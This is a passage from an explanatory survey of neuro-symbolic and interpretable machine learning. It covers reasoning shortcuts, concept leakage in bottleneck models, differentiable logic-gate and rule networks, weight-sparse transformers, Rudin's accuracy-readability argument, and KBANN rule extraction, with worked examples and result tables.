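Researchers call solutions like the swap reasoning shortcuts. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a shortcut as a set of concept predictions that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. In their example, a car has to stop for pedestrians and red lights. If its network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops every time, though the network's explanation is wrong. But if someone reuses the network's concepts in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians during one.

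One can count the shortcuts in a task before training anything. If α maps true concepts to predicted ones, and β gives the rules' answer for a combination of concepts, then α fits when β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g of true concepts in the training data. The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that fit, minus one for the right mapping.

For the exclusive-or, this gives 2 − 1 = 1. If the classifier processes both images together and can label each pair independently, each of the four pairs can map to either of the two pairs with the same answer. Then 2⁴ = 16 mappings fit, and the count rises to 16 − 1 = 15.

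The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the mappings the classifier can learn, and anything else the training procedure rewards or penalizes. Marconato and colleagues show the effect of the data with a network that learns to add handwritten digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. There are ten ways to label the 4 and the 5 that add up to 9, and six ways to label the 3 and the 2 that add up to 5. That makes 60 mappings, and the 59 that mislabel digits are shortcuts. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes all 59, because the 5 must be labeled correctly for 5 + 5 to equal 10, and the other sums then determine the remaining digits.

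For larger tasks, nobody can do this by hand. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, supply a program that turns the question into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable roles of 0 and 1 in exclusive-or.

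### How common shortcuts are, and what reduces them

A network doesn't have to learn a shortcut when a task allows one, but in the 2023 experiments networks nearly always did. Marconato and colleagues tested three hybrid designs. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the symbol combinations that lead to an answer, Semantic Loss penalizes combinations that break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. For each design, the researchers trained networks until they had 30 with near-perfect answers. All 90 networks trained on the exclusive-or of three bits had learned a shortcut. So had between 83% and 100% of those trained to add two digits, even though the training data covered every pair of digits.

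Making the networks process each digit separately reduced all of these figures to zero. Separate processing prevents errors such as exchanging the two digits in a sum, but it does not solve the problem for exclusive-or in general. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere reverses the answer for three bits, so a shared classifier that does this makes errors. For two bits the swap leaves the answer unchanged, so the classifier can mislabel every bit and still answer correctly.

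Separate processing also fails if the training data have gaps. In another test, networks that processed the digits separately saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with even digits only and eight with odd digits only. They could then swap even and odd digits and still get every sum right. The table gives each design's F1 score for naming the digits, which combines the share of a network's identifications that are right with the share of true cases it finds (100 is perfect).

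| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

With no remedy, Semantic Loss still scored 99.3 on the sums and Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1, so someone checking only the answers would have seen nothing wrong.

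Reconstruction achieved so little because it doesn't prevent a network from swapping the symbols for two digits. It adds a second network that has to redraw each image from the predicted symbols, plus some information about handwriting style. This stops the first network from using one symbol for two different digits, because the drawings would then come out wrong. A swap loses no information, so the second network can still redraw the images. The entropy penalty doesn't prevent swaps either, because it encourages a network to use all its symbols about equally often, and a network that swaps them can still do that.

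Labelling individual concepts is a more direct remedy. In the two-image exclusive-or, a single image labelled 0 rules out the swap, as long as the classifier treats all images of 0 alike. Larger tasks need more labels and, in the worst case, labels for every combination of concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels prevented all shortcuts in digit arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with the table above unless the labels are plentiful. Prototypes require fewer labels because the network compares each input with a few labelled examples of each concept. According to the same overview, both remedies worked on artificial images but not on real driving scenes.

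The driving scenes come from the BDD-OIA dataset, which has 21 concepts and four possible actions. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues found that concept labels raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its score for actions from 71.4 to 68.2. Some of the labels were poor, particularly those needed to predict left turns. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from their own benchmark that getting high-quality concepts is far from solved in both hybrid and ordinary networks.

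Training on several tasks at once can work very well without any concept labels. On a small set of digit pairs, all three designs scored about zero for the digits when they learned only to add, and 98 or more when they learned to add and multiply. The choice of tasks matters. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, requiring correct products as well as correct sums cuts the 60 mappings to four. (The overview lists only one, but swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sums nor the products.) A third task, deciding whether the first digit is larger than the second, would leave only the correct mapping.

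If none of this is feasible, a network can still report low confidence in the affected symbols. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) shows that ordinary hybrids don't do this. Its method trains several classifiers, encourages them to settle on different shortcuts and averages their predictions. For an image of 1 followed by an image of 0, the average would give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a 50% chance each. Both pairs produce the right answer, so only the digits are uncertain. A single classifier that treats the images independently cannot represent this. If it gives each image a 50% chance of being a 1, it also gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) a 25% chance each, and those pairs produce the wrong answer. The averaging does not correct any symbol, but people can use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to label.

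Shortcuts also seem to depend on the form in which a unit passes on its result. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tied each network output to one logical statement, whereas earlier methods passed on soft probabilities. This significantly reduced shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks. Soft probabilities also cause a separate problem, even when every symbol is correctly labeled.

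### Concept leakage

If labels are available for all the concepts, the builder can train the units to match them, as in a concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) writes such a model as f(g(x)). The function g turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into concepts like "bone spurs", and f turns those concepts into a prediction, such as the severity of arthritis. The prediction should depend on the X-ray only through the concepts.

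In most of these models, a concept unit passes on a score between 0 and 1, which leaves room for other information. Suppose the unit for bone spurs gives these scores:

| Bone spurs? | Narrowed joint? | Score for "bone spurs" | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.01 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.49 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.51 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 1 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the unit classifies spurs correctly every time. Yet its score also shows whether the joint is narrowed, a concept for which the model has no unit. If the model has to predict narrowing, and the four cases are equally common, the next layer can do so perfectly from the spurs score alone. If the unit passed on only 0 or 1, it would send the same value for 0.51 as for 0.99, and the next layer could predict narrowing no better than chance.

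Researchers call this extra information "leakage". *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the answer that the graded scores add to the yes-or-no values. In this example, that is one bit. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model whose score for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped the model predict "male".

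Leakage also interferes with corrections. Suppose a doctor sees spurs on the X-ray and changes 0.51 to 1, intending only to confirm them. The next layer treats 1 much like 0.99, so the model now predicts a narrowed joint.

The numbers in the table are contrived, but real leaks can be large. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models to grade osteoarthritis from X-rays using only one of ten medical concepts at a time. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave a root-mean-square error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Models that learned both stages jointly had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, even though they had to estimate the concept from the X-ray. With all ten concepts the joint model's error was 0.42, so restricting it to one concept raised its error only slightly. The score for that concept must have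 carried much other information about the grade.

Joint training encourages the first stage to pass on anything that improves the final prediction. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest training the second stage separately on the true concept values, so that it never learns to use anything else. Training the second stage on the scores of an already trained first stage is not enough. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tried this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" on images of digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always no. A second network still used the two scores to tell odd digits from even ones 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This was possible because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it also reflects other things about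 the image.

Rounding the scores to 0 and 1 removes much of the leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with graded scores were highly accurate on data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer, and rounding reduced their accuracy to about 50%. But many yes-or-no values together can still convey a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by dividing the space of images at random. With 100 of these, a network correctly classified digits as odd or even 78% of the time from yes-or-no values and 92% of the time from graded scores. Rounding also hampers gradient descent, just as if-then rules do.

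*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced two scores intended to measure leakage, and *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives explicit formulas for them. The first, concept-task leakage, is (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y), or zero if that is negative. I(ĉ; y) is the information that the predicted concept ĉ gives about the answer y, I(c; y) is the information that the true concept c gives about it, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. For the bone spurs unit this is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible value. The second score, interconcept leakage, makes a similar comparison between pairs of concepts.

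*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concept-task leakage scores for four designs, each from a single training run. The standard bottleneck model scored 0.052, a design that represents each concept by several numbers scored 0.098, and a probabilistic design scored 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore no evidence that the concepts explain the answer.

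Leakage can be a useful warning. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if graded scores predict the answer much better than yes-or-no values, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or need refining. In the X-ray example, the obvious step would be to add a unit for narrowed joints.

### What happens to the rules

A concept can be spread over several units, be encoded in the wrong unit, or share its unit with information that isn't part of the concept. Each of these has a different effect on the rules people read from the symbolic part.

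If a network spreads "red light" over three units, the rule "if unit 2 is on, stop" may describe the network correctly, but its condition doesn't correspond to anything a person could name. Changing the layer's axes would help where relabeling unit 2 would not, provided that the layer has only mixed its concepts in a way that another matrix can undo.

If a unit labelled "red light" actually responds to pedestrians, the rule "if red light, stop" is easy to read and matches the network exactly, but it is wrong about what was in the street. The rule's fidelity and accuracy can both be 100%, so the error doesn't show up in either measure. It can be found by comparing the unit's activations with labelled images. Relabelling fixes the rules if two units have simply swapped meanings, but not if the network has merged two concepts into one symbol. Extraction methods that assume units keep their original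 meaning during training, as KBANN's does, can make this error.

With leakage, the unit's label is still correct, but the rule is incomplete. In the X-ray example, the rule "if there are bone spurs, the joint is narrowed" agrees with the network in only half of the cases, so a fidelity test would reveal the problem. Adding thresholds could restore full fidelity, as in "the joint is narrowed if the spurs score is between 0.25 and 0.5 or above 0.75", but this rule would mislead a doctor who took it for a finding about bone spurs. Layers that produce logical formulas over concept scores, such as the entropy-based concept layer, can have the same problem.

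Hybrids that learn both their concepts and their rules can get both wrong and still answer correctly. Suppose that the network in the exclusive-or task has a separate classifier for each image and must also learn the rule. It can swap 0 and 1 in the second image only and learn the rule "output 1 if the symbols match". Every answer is then correct, although the rule is the opposite of the true one. Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut. They report that concept labels help but do not guarantee the right rules, even when the network predicts the concepts accurately.

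## What it costs to keep a network readable while it trains

Training can make a unit represent something other than what it was named for. A stricter approach restricts the layers so that every unit must become a logical statement, or at least a combination of very few inputs. Models built this way often score lower than ordinary networks, and a low score can have two different causes.

Sometimes no setting of the weights would make the model compute the right function, which is a limit on its expressive range. Logistic regression, for example, passes a single weighted sum through an S-shaped function, so it cannot compute the exclusive-or of its inputs however it is trained. In other cases suitable weights exist but gradient descent doesn't find them, which is a problem of trainability. Both problems lower accuracy, so accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The distinction matters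 because better training can help only with trainability.

Reimann and Schwung (2019), in *Neural Logic Rule Layers*, give a fairly clean example of a network that is hard to train. They built networks from soft versions of AND and OR and trained them on ten simple functions of two numbers. In one design with ten units per layer, a network with two logical layers scored 97% overall and one with three scored 69%. The extra layer could have copied its inputs, so the larger network can compute everything the smaller one can, and the drop must come from training.

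Exclusive-or was also the worst-learned function at every network width, although two stacked layers can represent it for true and false inputs. That result is harder to interpret because the test inputs were fractions, for which different ways of building exclusive-or give different outputs. When both inputs are 0.5, "one or the other, and not both" gives 0.56, while "the first without the second, or the second without the first" gives 0.44.

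### A network made of logic gates

In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, Yue and Jha (2024) replace the weighted sums of an ordinary network with logic gates. Everything in the network is continuous during training, so that it has a gradient, and becomes strictly true or false afterwards.

The first layer turns numbers into conditions. Suppose an applicant's income is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold unit computes 1/(1 + e^(−s(x − b))), where x is the income, b is a cut-off and s sets the steepness. With a cut-off of 0.5 and the starting steepness of 2, the output is 0.55, barely above undecided. If training raises the steepness to 20, the output is 0.88. The finished network uses a hard step and outputs 1. Each numerical input has four or six threshold units, and training adjusts all their cut-offs. If a cut-off drifts below 0 or above 1, its condition is always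 true or always false and drops out of the final rules.

The next layers consist of gates with two inputs each, a and b. Two inputs have four true-or-false combinations, and a gate can answer true or false to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible operators. Each has a soft form. These are the three most familiar ones:

| Operator | Soft form | Output for a = 0.9, b = 0.8 | Slope with respect to a |
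|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ab | 0.72 | b = 0.8 |
| OR | a + b − ab | 0.98 | 1 − b = 0.2 |
| Exclusive-or | a + b − 2ab | 0.26 | 1 − 2b = −0.6 |

The soft forms give the usual truth tables when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, they give the probabilities that would hold if a and b were independent events.

The network learns which operator each gate should use. During training, a gate's output is a weighted average over the operators, with shares that add up to 1. If AND has a share of 0.7, OR 0.2, exclusive-or 0.1 and the others practically nothing, the output for the inputs in the table is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.726. If a higher output would reduce the error, gradient descent shifts share towards operators whose own output is above 0.726, so OR gains share while AND and exclusive-or lose it. Over many examples, one operator usually comes to dominate.

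The network learns its wiring in the same way. Each input of a gate starts as a weighted average of several outputs from the previous layer, and training shifts the weight toward one of them. Yue and Jha alternate between training the operators and the wiring, holding one fixed while the other changes. This gave better average results than training both together. For each class, a final layer counts how many of the gates connected to that class are on, and the network predicts the class with the highest count.

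When training ends, each gate keeps only its largest operator and each connection only its strongest candidate. The gate above becomes a plain AND, and a standard algebra program then simplifies the formulas. Discarding the other operators and candidates can change some answers, because training minimised the error of the soft network. According to Yue and Jha, the loss of accuracy is typically small because most gates have already converged on one operator, and discarding the rest occasionally reduces overfitting.

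### Why the gradients fade

The soft AND of ten inputs is their product, and its slope with respect to one input is the product of the other nine. If all the inputs are 0.5, the slope is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. In a linear unit, the slope with respect to an input is that input's weight, no matter how many others there are. Building the AND from two-input gates gives the same small slope, because the chain computes the same product.

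The problem gets worse when some inputs are false. If two of the ten are exactly 0, the slope is zero for all ten. Raising either of the two alone would leave the product at 0, so the gradient does not reflect the benefit of raising both.

Logic networks have a related problem at the start of training. A gate that gives all 16 operators equal shares outputs exactly 0.5 for any inputs, because the operators come in opposite pairs, such as AND and not-AND, whose outputs add up to 1. Its slope is therefore zero, and the layers before it learn nothing. Random starting weights make the shares slightly unequal, but the slope is still small. Yue and Jha restrict each gate to eight operators: AND, OR, exclusive-or, the opposites of these three, and the two that copy one input, a or b. With equal shares, the output is then (3 + a + b)/8, which has a slope of 1/8 for each input. Through three such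 layers, the slope along any one path is (1/8)³, again about 0.002.

Builders of logic networks partly get around this by training with incorrect slopes. With the straight-through estimator, a unit outputs its rounded value, but training uses the slope of the soft version. In *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators*, Wei and Zhu (2024) replace the product with the minimum of the inputs and write true and false as 1 and −1. If three of ten inputs are false, each of the three gets a slope of 1/3. Raising only one of them would not change the minimum, but the slope still pushes training in a useful direction.

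### Rule networks and the last layer

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) uses ANDs with any number of inputs, followed by a layer of ORs. Each AND is a rule, and an output is true if any of its rules fires.

Each weight w lies between −1 and 1. A positive weight is the probability that the rule requires the input, and the absolute value of a negative weight is the probability that the rule requires the input's absence. Each input c contributes a factor of 1 − w(1 − c) if w is positive and 1 − |w|c if w is negative. The rule's output is the product of these factors and an extra factor for information missing from the data.

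In one example, a rule has weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". A light red ball scores 1 × 1 × 0.85 = 0.85 and a light green one 1 × 0.35 × 0.85 = 0.30. After training, a search goes through each weight in turn and either drops it or rounds it to 1 or −1, whichever gives the lower error. This might turn the example's weights into 1, −1 and 0, which means "a ball that is not green". The search makes the method slow. Rules that contribute nothing stop receiving gradients, so the training procedure regularly replaces them with random new ones.

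Perreault and colleagues compared this design with an earlier one, the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which has similar ANDs and ORs but ends in an ordinary linear layer. The scores below are F1 scores, and the rule counts are averages over five training runs.

| Data | Logic only: F1 | Logic only: rules | RRL: F1 | RRL: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 8 | 100 | 314 |
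| Chess endgames | 99.3 | 9 | 99.5 | 462 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 7 | 98.9 | 35 |
| Monk's second problem | 79.2 | 19 | 95.3 | 101 |
| Balance scale | 57.5 | 94 | 73.9 | 692 |
| Census incomes | 65.4 | 69 | 80.3 | 2,855 |

In tic-tac-toe, the task is to tell from a finished board whether X has won. X can win in eight ways, and the logic-only network learned exactly those eight rules. RRL was just as accurate, but it learned only three quarters of them, along with hundreds of other rules.

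The low scores in the table have different causes. Monk's second problem is an artificial puzzle that 15 rules solve perfectly. The logic-only network has room for 128 rules but found only about half of the 15, so the failure is in training. In the balance-scale data, the answer depends on whether weight times distance is greater on the left or on the right. Rules can capture this comparison only by listing all 625 cases, so the limit is in what the rules can express. RRL's weighted sums suit this task better.

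The gap for census incomes may be partly an artefact. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scores 70.5 in this comparison and 80.6 in Wei and Zhu's, apparently on the same data, while RRL scores about 80 in both. Different ways of averaging F1 over the two classes could produce this pattern.

Perreault and colleagues say that RRL's linear layer helps gradients reach the rest of the network. The formulas show why. If one rule of an OR already fires at 0.95, the slope for every other rule is at most 0.05, so the others nearly stop learning. In a linear layer, each rule's slope equals its weight, whatever the other rules do. This has the usual drawback of linear layers. RRL's rules are very short, often a single condition, but the decision depends on how hundreds of them add up, which Perreault and colleagues call a distributed representation.

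Wei and Zhu's network also keeps a final linear layer. Their loan example is easy to follow because it has only two rules. The rejection rule is false (−1) and the approval rule is true (1). The score for approval is −1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7 = 0.4 and the score for rejection is −1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −0.6, so the network approves the loan.

### Linear layers with few connections

A network can also keep its weighted sums but limit how many inputs they use. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, do this for a layer whose inputs are named concepts. For each concept, the layer adds up the absolute values of its outgoing weights. It converts these totals into shares, divides the shares by the largest one, and multiplies each concept's value by its scaled share before computing the usual weighted sums.

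Suppose the totals are 3 for "steady income", 2 for "debts" and 0.5 for "owns a home". With the standard conversion (a softmax with a temperature of 1), the multipliers are 1, 0.37 and 0.08. The entropy of the shares is highest when they are all equal, so penalizing it encourages the network to concentrate on a few concepts.

To get a rule, the method keeps the concepts with a multiplier of at least 0.5 and rounds their values to yes or no. It then lists each combination that occurs in the data with the network's answer, and uses OR to join the combinations that lead to "approve". In the example, only income would appear in the rule, although the network still receives debts, multiplied by 0.37. The rule is therefore an approximation, unless training has pushed the multipliers close to 0 or 1.

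The restriction cost hardly any accuracy on four datasets. The table compares the layer with an ordinary network and gives the fidelity of its formulas:

| Task | Ordinary network: accuracy (%) | Entropy-based layer: accuracy (%) | Fidelity of formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care | 77.8 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Electoral democracy or not | 94.5 | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Odd or even digit | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
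| Species of bird | 93.1 | 93.0 | 99.9 |

In intensive care, though, the formulas disagree with the network for about one patient in five. If Barbiero and colleagues calculated the fidelity for birds one species at a time, a formula that matched no birds would score about 99.5%, since there are 200 species. The formulas also varied between training runs, and the measure of how often the same concepts recurred was 29% for intensive care and 36% for birds. The layer trains well largely because it is still a linear layer, and the readable formulas are a summary made afterwards.

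Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied a much simpler restriction to language models at OpenAI. They forced most weights to be zero throughout training, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do a given task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar prediction error. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model was not duplicating its work. Many units and connections corresponded to recognisable concepts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually.

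The models in the 16-fold comparison had similar errors, so the drawback of keeping a network readable must lie elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights made models easier to interpret but less capable. In a post about the work, the OpenAI team call the models "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and doubt that anyone will ever train frontier models this way. One possible workaround is to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one through linear layers that translate between their activations. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) describes another, which is to decompose the weights of an ordinary model after training.

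### Twenty tables, compared twice

The most detailed evidence on how logic gates affect performance comes from 20 public datasets in table form, many of them medical. Yue and Jha's logic network did better than an ordinary network on 13 of them, worse on six and equally well on one. Suh and Jha (2026) used the same 20 datasets in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, and the ordinary network did better on 18.

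The second comparison favors the ordinary network. Suh and Jha wanted to use it as a teacher for the logic network, so they enlarged it until it scored higher on validation data. The table shows balanced accuracy on six of the datasets. This measure averages the accuracy over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The last column gives the best result from four ways of using the teacher.

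| Dataset | Ordinary, 2024 | Logic, 2024 | Ordinary, 2026 | Logic, 2026 | Logic with teacher, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 94.7 | 69.1 | 97.00 | 72.63 | 75.46 |
| Liver | 69.1 | 66.5 | 79.30 | 59.38 | 74.93 |
| PDAC (pancreatic cancer) | 58.4 | 59.6 | 83.70 | 56.35 | 56.76 |
| Stroke | 62.3 | 76.2 | 94.90 | 77.28 | 75.42 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 66.6 | 67.6 | 68.90 | 66.28 | 68.38 |
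| Mushroom | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Some of the ordinary network's gains, such as its rise from 62.3 to 94.9 on Stroke, look too large to come from its size alone. One possible explanation is that the teacher's scores, though labeled as balanced in the table, are plain accuracies, which a model can raise by nearly always giving the more common answer. The gap on Letter is more trustworthy because it is about 25 points in both studies.

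Conditions on 16 measurements are enough to score well on Letter, a letter-recognition task. In Wei and Zhu's comparison, on what appears to be the same data, standard decision trees score 88 and the rule network with a final linear layer scores 95.8, against 97.2 for the best black box whose score is clear. Yue and Jha suggest that rules may be unsuitable for Letter because decision trees also did badly in their tests, but those trees were tiny and used about six operations per prediction. The logic network's problem is more likely its small size, its training or its unweighted vote count.

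Suh and Jha's remedy, distillation, trains the logic network on the teacher's probabilities as well as the correct labels. A label is all or nothing, whereas the teacher might give "diseased" a probability of 0.88. Dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature T makes its answer softer still, and a temperature of 2 turns 0.88 into 0.73. The quantity to minimise is

α × T² × KL(teacher, student) + (1 − α) × CE(student, label)

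where KL measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's, CE measures how badly the student predicts the correct label, and α sets the balance. (Fitting a decision tree to a network's answers, one of the main extraction methods, is a similar idea.)

The finished logic network has the same form as before, so any improvement must come from better training. The score on Liver rose from 59.38 to 74.93, which suggests that ordinary training had missed a much better set of gates. The size of that gain is doubtful because the other three ways of using the teacher reached only 60 to 64, the 2024 average without any teacher was 66.5, and the test set in that study had only 145 people. The gain was 0.41 points on PDAC, and there was none on Stroke. Two of the distilled networks beat their teachers, which suggests that soft targets help training in general, beyond transferring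 the teacher's knowledge.

Readable models can also take longer to train. On a larger dataset of census incomes, finding and training a logic network took about 13 hours and reached 82.64% accuracy, while the ordinary network trained in five minutes and reached 85.50%. A logic network trained with the ordinary network as its teacher, and without a search for the best settings, reached 82.60% in three hours. Once trained, logic networks need far less computation to run. On the Letter dataset, one prediction takes about 23,500 basic logic operations, compared with 12.4 million for the ordinary network.

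### Eight votes to seven

Suh and Jha illustrate the readability of their networks with a patient from a hepatitis dataset. The network, which uses four of the 12 available measurements, correctly classified the patient as diseased by 8 votes to 7. Tracing the winning votes back to their conditions, they explain the classification by the patient's levels of three liver enzymes. Alkaline phosphatase was above 40.62, AST was below about 55, and GGT was below about 36.

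Anyone can check these conditions against the patient's blood test, but the explanation leaves out the seven votes for "healthy". A doctor would not learn from it that the decision was as close as it could be, or which measurement could have reversed it. The three conditions also can't be used as a rule for the next patient, who might meet all three and still get more votes for "healthy" because of the fourth measurement. Doctors usually regard high AST and GGT as the warning sign, so a reader would want to know why low values count toward disease here.

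The network itself is transparent, in that every gate and every vote is open to inspection. But the reason for the decision is that eight is more than seven, and a complete explanation has to include both sides. This comes from the final layer, which is really a linear layer whose weights are all 0 or 1. In Perreault and colleagues' design the final layer is an OR, so a single rule that fires is a sufficient reason and nothing on the other side could have outweighed it. For kidney disease, they found four such rules that classify all 400 people in the dataset correctly, one of which is simply "if the patient has diabetes, kidney disease". The corresponding RRL model needed 13 weighted rules, and its reader has to do a small sum for each patient. (Neither set is a medical finding, as Perreault and colleagues stress, because the dataset is so small.)

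### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, argues that accuracy and readability need not conflict. On structured data with meaningful columns, simple and complicated models often perform about equally well once the data are carefully prepared. Rudin reasons that many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, and that a large enough collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. A readable model also makes errors in the data easier to notice, and correcting them may improve accuracy more than a complicated model would. Explanations added to a black box afterwards are unreliable because they cannot match the model everywhere unless they are accurate enough to replace it.

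Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as well. The 2024 results are consistent with this, since eight very different kinds of model all scored between 62.5 and 68.1 on the COMPAS data.

Most replies to Rudin in this literature are about performance. Suh and Jha object that inherently readable models are often somewhat less accurate, and Barbiero and colleagues object that black boxes still get the best results on hard tasks. Rudin's argument can hold despite both objections, because it is mainly about whether good simple models exist. Rudin concedes that finding them can be computationally hard. On Monk's second problem, for example, a perfect set of 15 rules exists, but gradient descent found only half of it.

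For tables with meaningful columns, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. Across 13 datasets, Wei and Zhu's rule network had a slightly higher normalised average than the best black box (0.857 against 0.850), although they were testing their own method. This support also depends on what counts as readable, because some of their networks have layers of 1,024 units whose outputs feed a weighted sum. Perreault and colleagues' results show that if the model has to be a short list of rules, each sufficient on its own, the losses are small on some tables and large on others.

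The case is weaker for raw signals. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (Yue and Jha, 2025) reports competitive accuracy on 51 time-series datasets, but its method first converts each series into a few dozen summary statistics, so the rules are only as readable as those statistics. For images, Wei and Zhu's network scored 90.0 on pictures of clothing, about the same as the strongest tree-based methods, but the comparison did not include networks designed for images. Barbiero and colleagues' layer nearly matched a black box on pictures of birds, but it relied on an ordinary, unreadable image network to turn pixels into concepts. For language, the weight-sparse transformers are easier to read than ordinary models, but even their builders consider them too inefficient for the largest models.

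## Extracting rules from the weights, unit by unit

One can train a network freely and write down rules for it afterwards, instead of restricting it so that people can read it. This is easiest if the network began as a set of rules, because its units then already have names. KBANN networks begin this way, and the best-known method for extracting rules from the weights depends on that starting point.

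### From rules to a network

*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* uses a small rule base as an example. A is true if B and C are true, and C is true if I and J are true. Either of two rules can make B true. The first requires H to be false, and the second requires G to be true and F to be false. KBANN therefore adds a unit for each of these two rules, X and Y, to the units for the letters, and B turns on if X or Y is on.

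Lecture notes from Kansas State University (2000) explain how to set the weights. Required conditions get a weight of w and forbidden ones get −w. The unit turns on when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold, which is the negative of its constant. The threshold is nw − φ for a rule with n required conditions and w − φ for an "or". With w = 4 and φ = 2, unit A has a threshold of 6, so it turns on only when both B and C are active. Unit B has a threshold of 2, so X or Y alone is enough to turn it on.

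KBANN then adds links that are not in the rules, with weights close to zero, and changes every weight and constant by a small random amount. Before training, the heavy links make the network give the same answers as the rules. Training can then use the light links to add conditions that whoever wrote the rules overlooked.

Training is ordinary gradient descent on labelled examples. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, also shrank all the weights slightly at each step, which was supposed to make the network easier to interpret. Their trained networks classified examples better than the original rules, but the improvements consisted of small changes to many weights, and one network had about 3,000 links. Extracting rules puts the improvements back into a form that an expert can check and other programs can use.

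### Two assumptions about trained units

Towell and Shavlik make the two assumptions that were usual at the time. The first is that every unit in the trained network is nearly on or nearly off, so a link carries either its full weight or nothing. The second is that training has left each unit's meaning roughly unchanged, so the extracted rules can keep the names from the original rule base.

Suppose a unit Z has weights of +1 from B, C and D, and a threshold of 1.5. If B and C are both at 0.6 and D is at 0, the sum is 1.2 and Z stays off. Rounding each activation to 0 or 1 gives a sum of 2, which wrongly predicts that Z is on. The opposite error is also possible. If B is at 1 and C and D are at 0.4, the sum is 1.8 and Z turns on, but rounding gives a sum of 1 and predicts that Z is off.

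A unit's meaning tends to shift when the rule base has no term for something the task requires. According to Towell and Shavlik, training then modifies existing units to make up for the missing term. A unit named B may come to respond partly to something else, the same hidden error as in the unit that reported pedestrians as red lights. Towell and Shavlik found meanings quite stable in the networks they examined, but recommended that the system flag any rule whose unit has shifted a lot. One can also give the network spare units for the missing terms. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1991), Towell, Craven and Shavlik extracted rules for newly constructed features alongside revised versions of the original rules.

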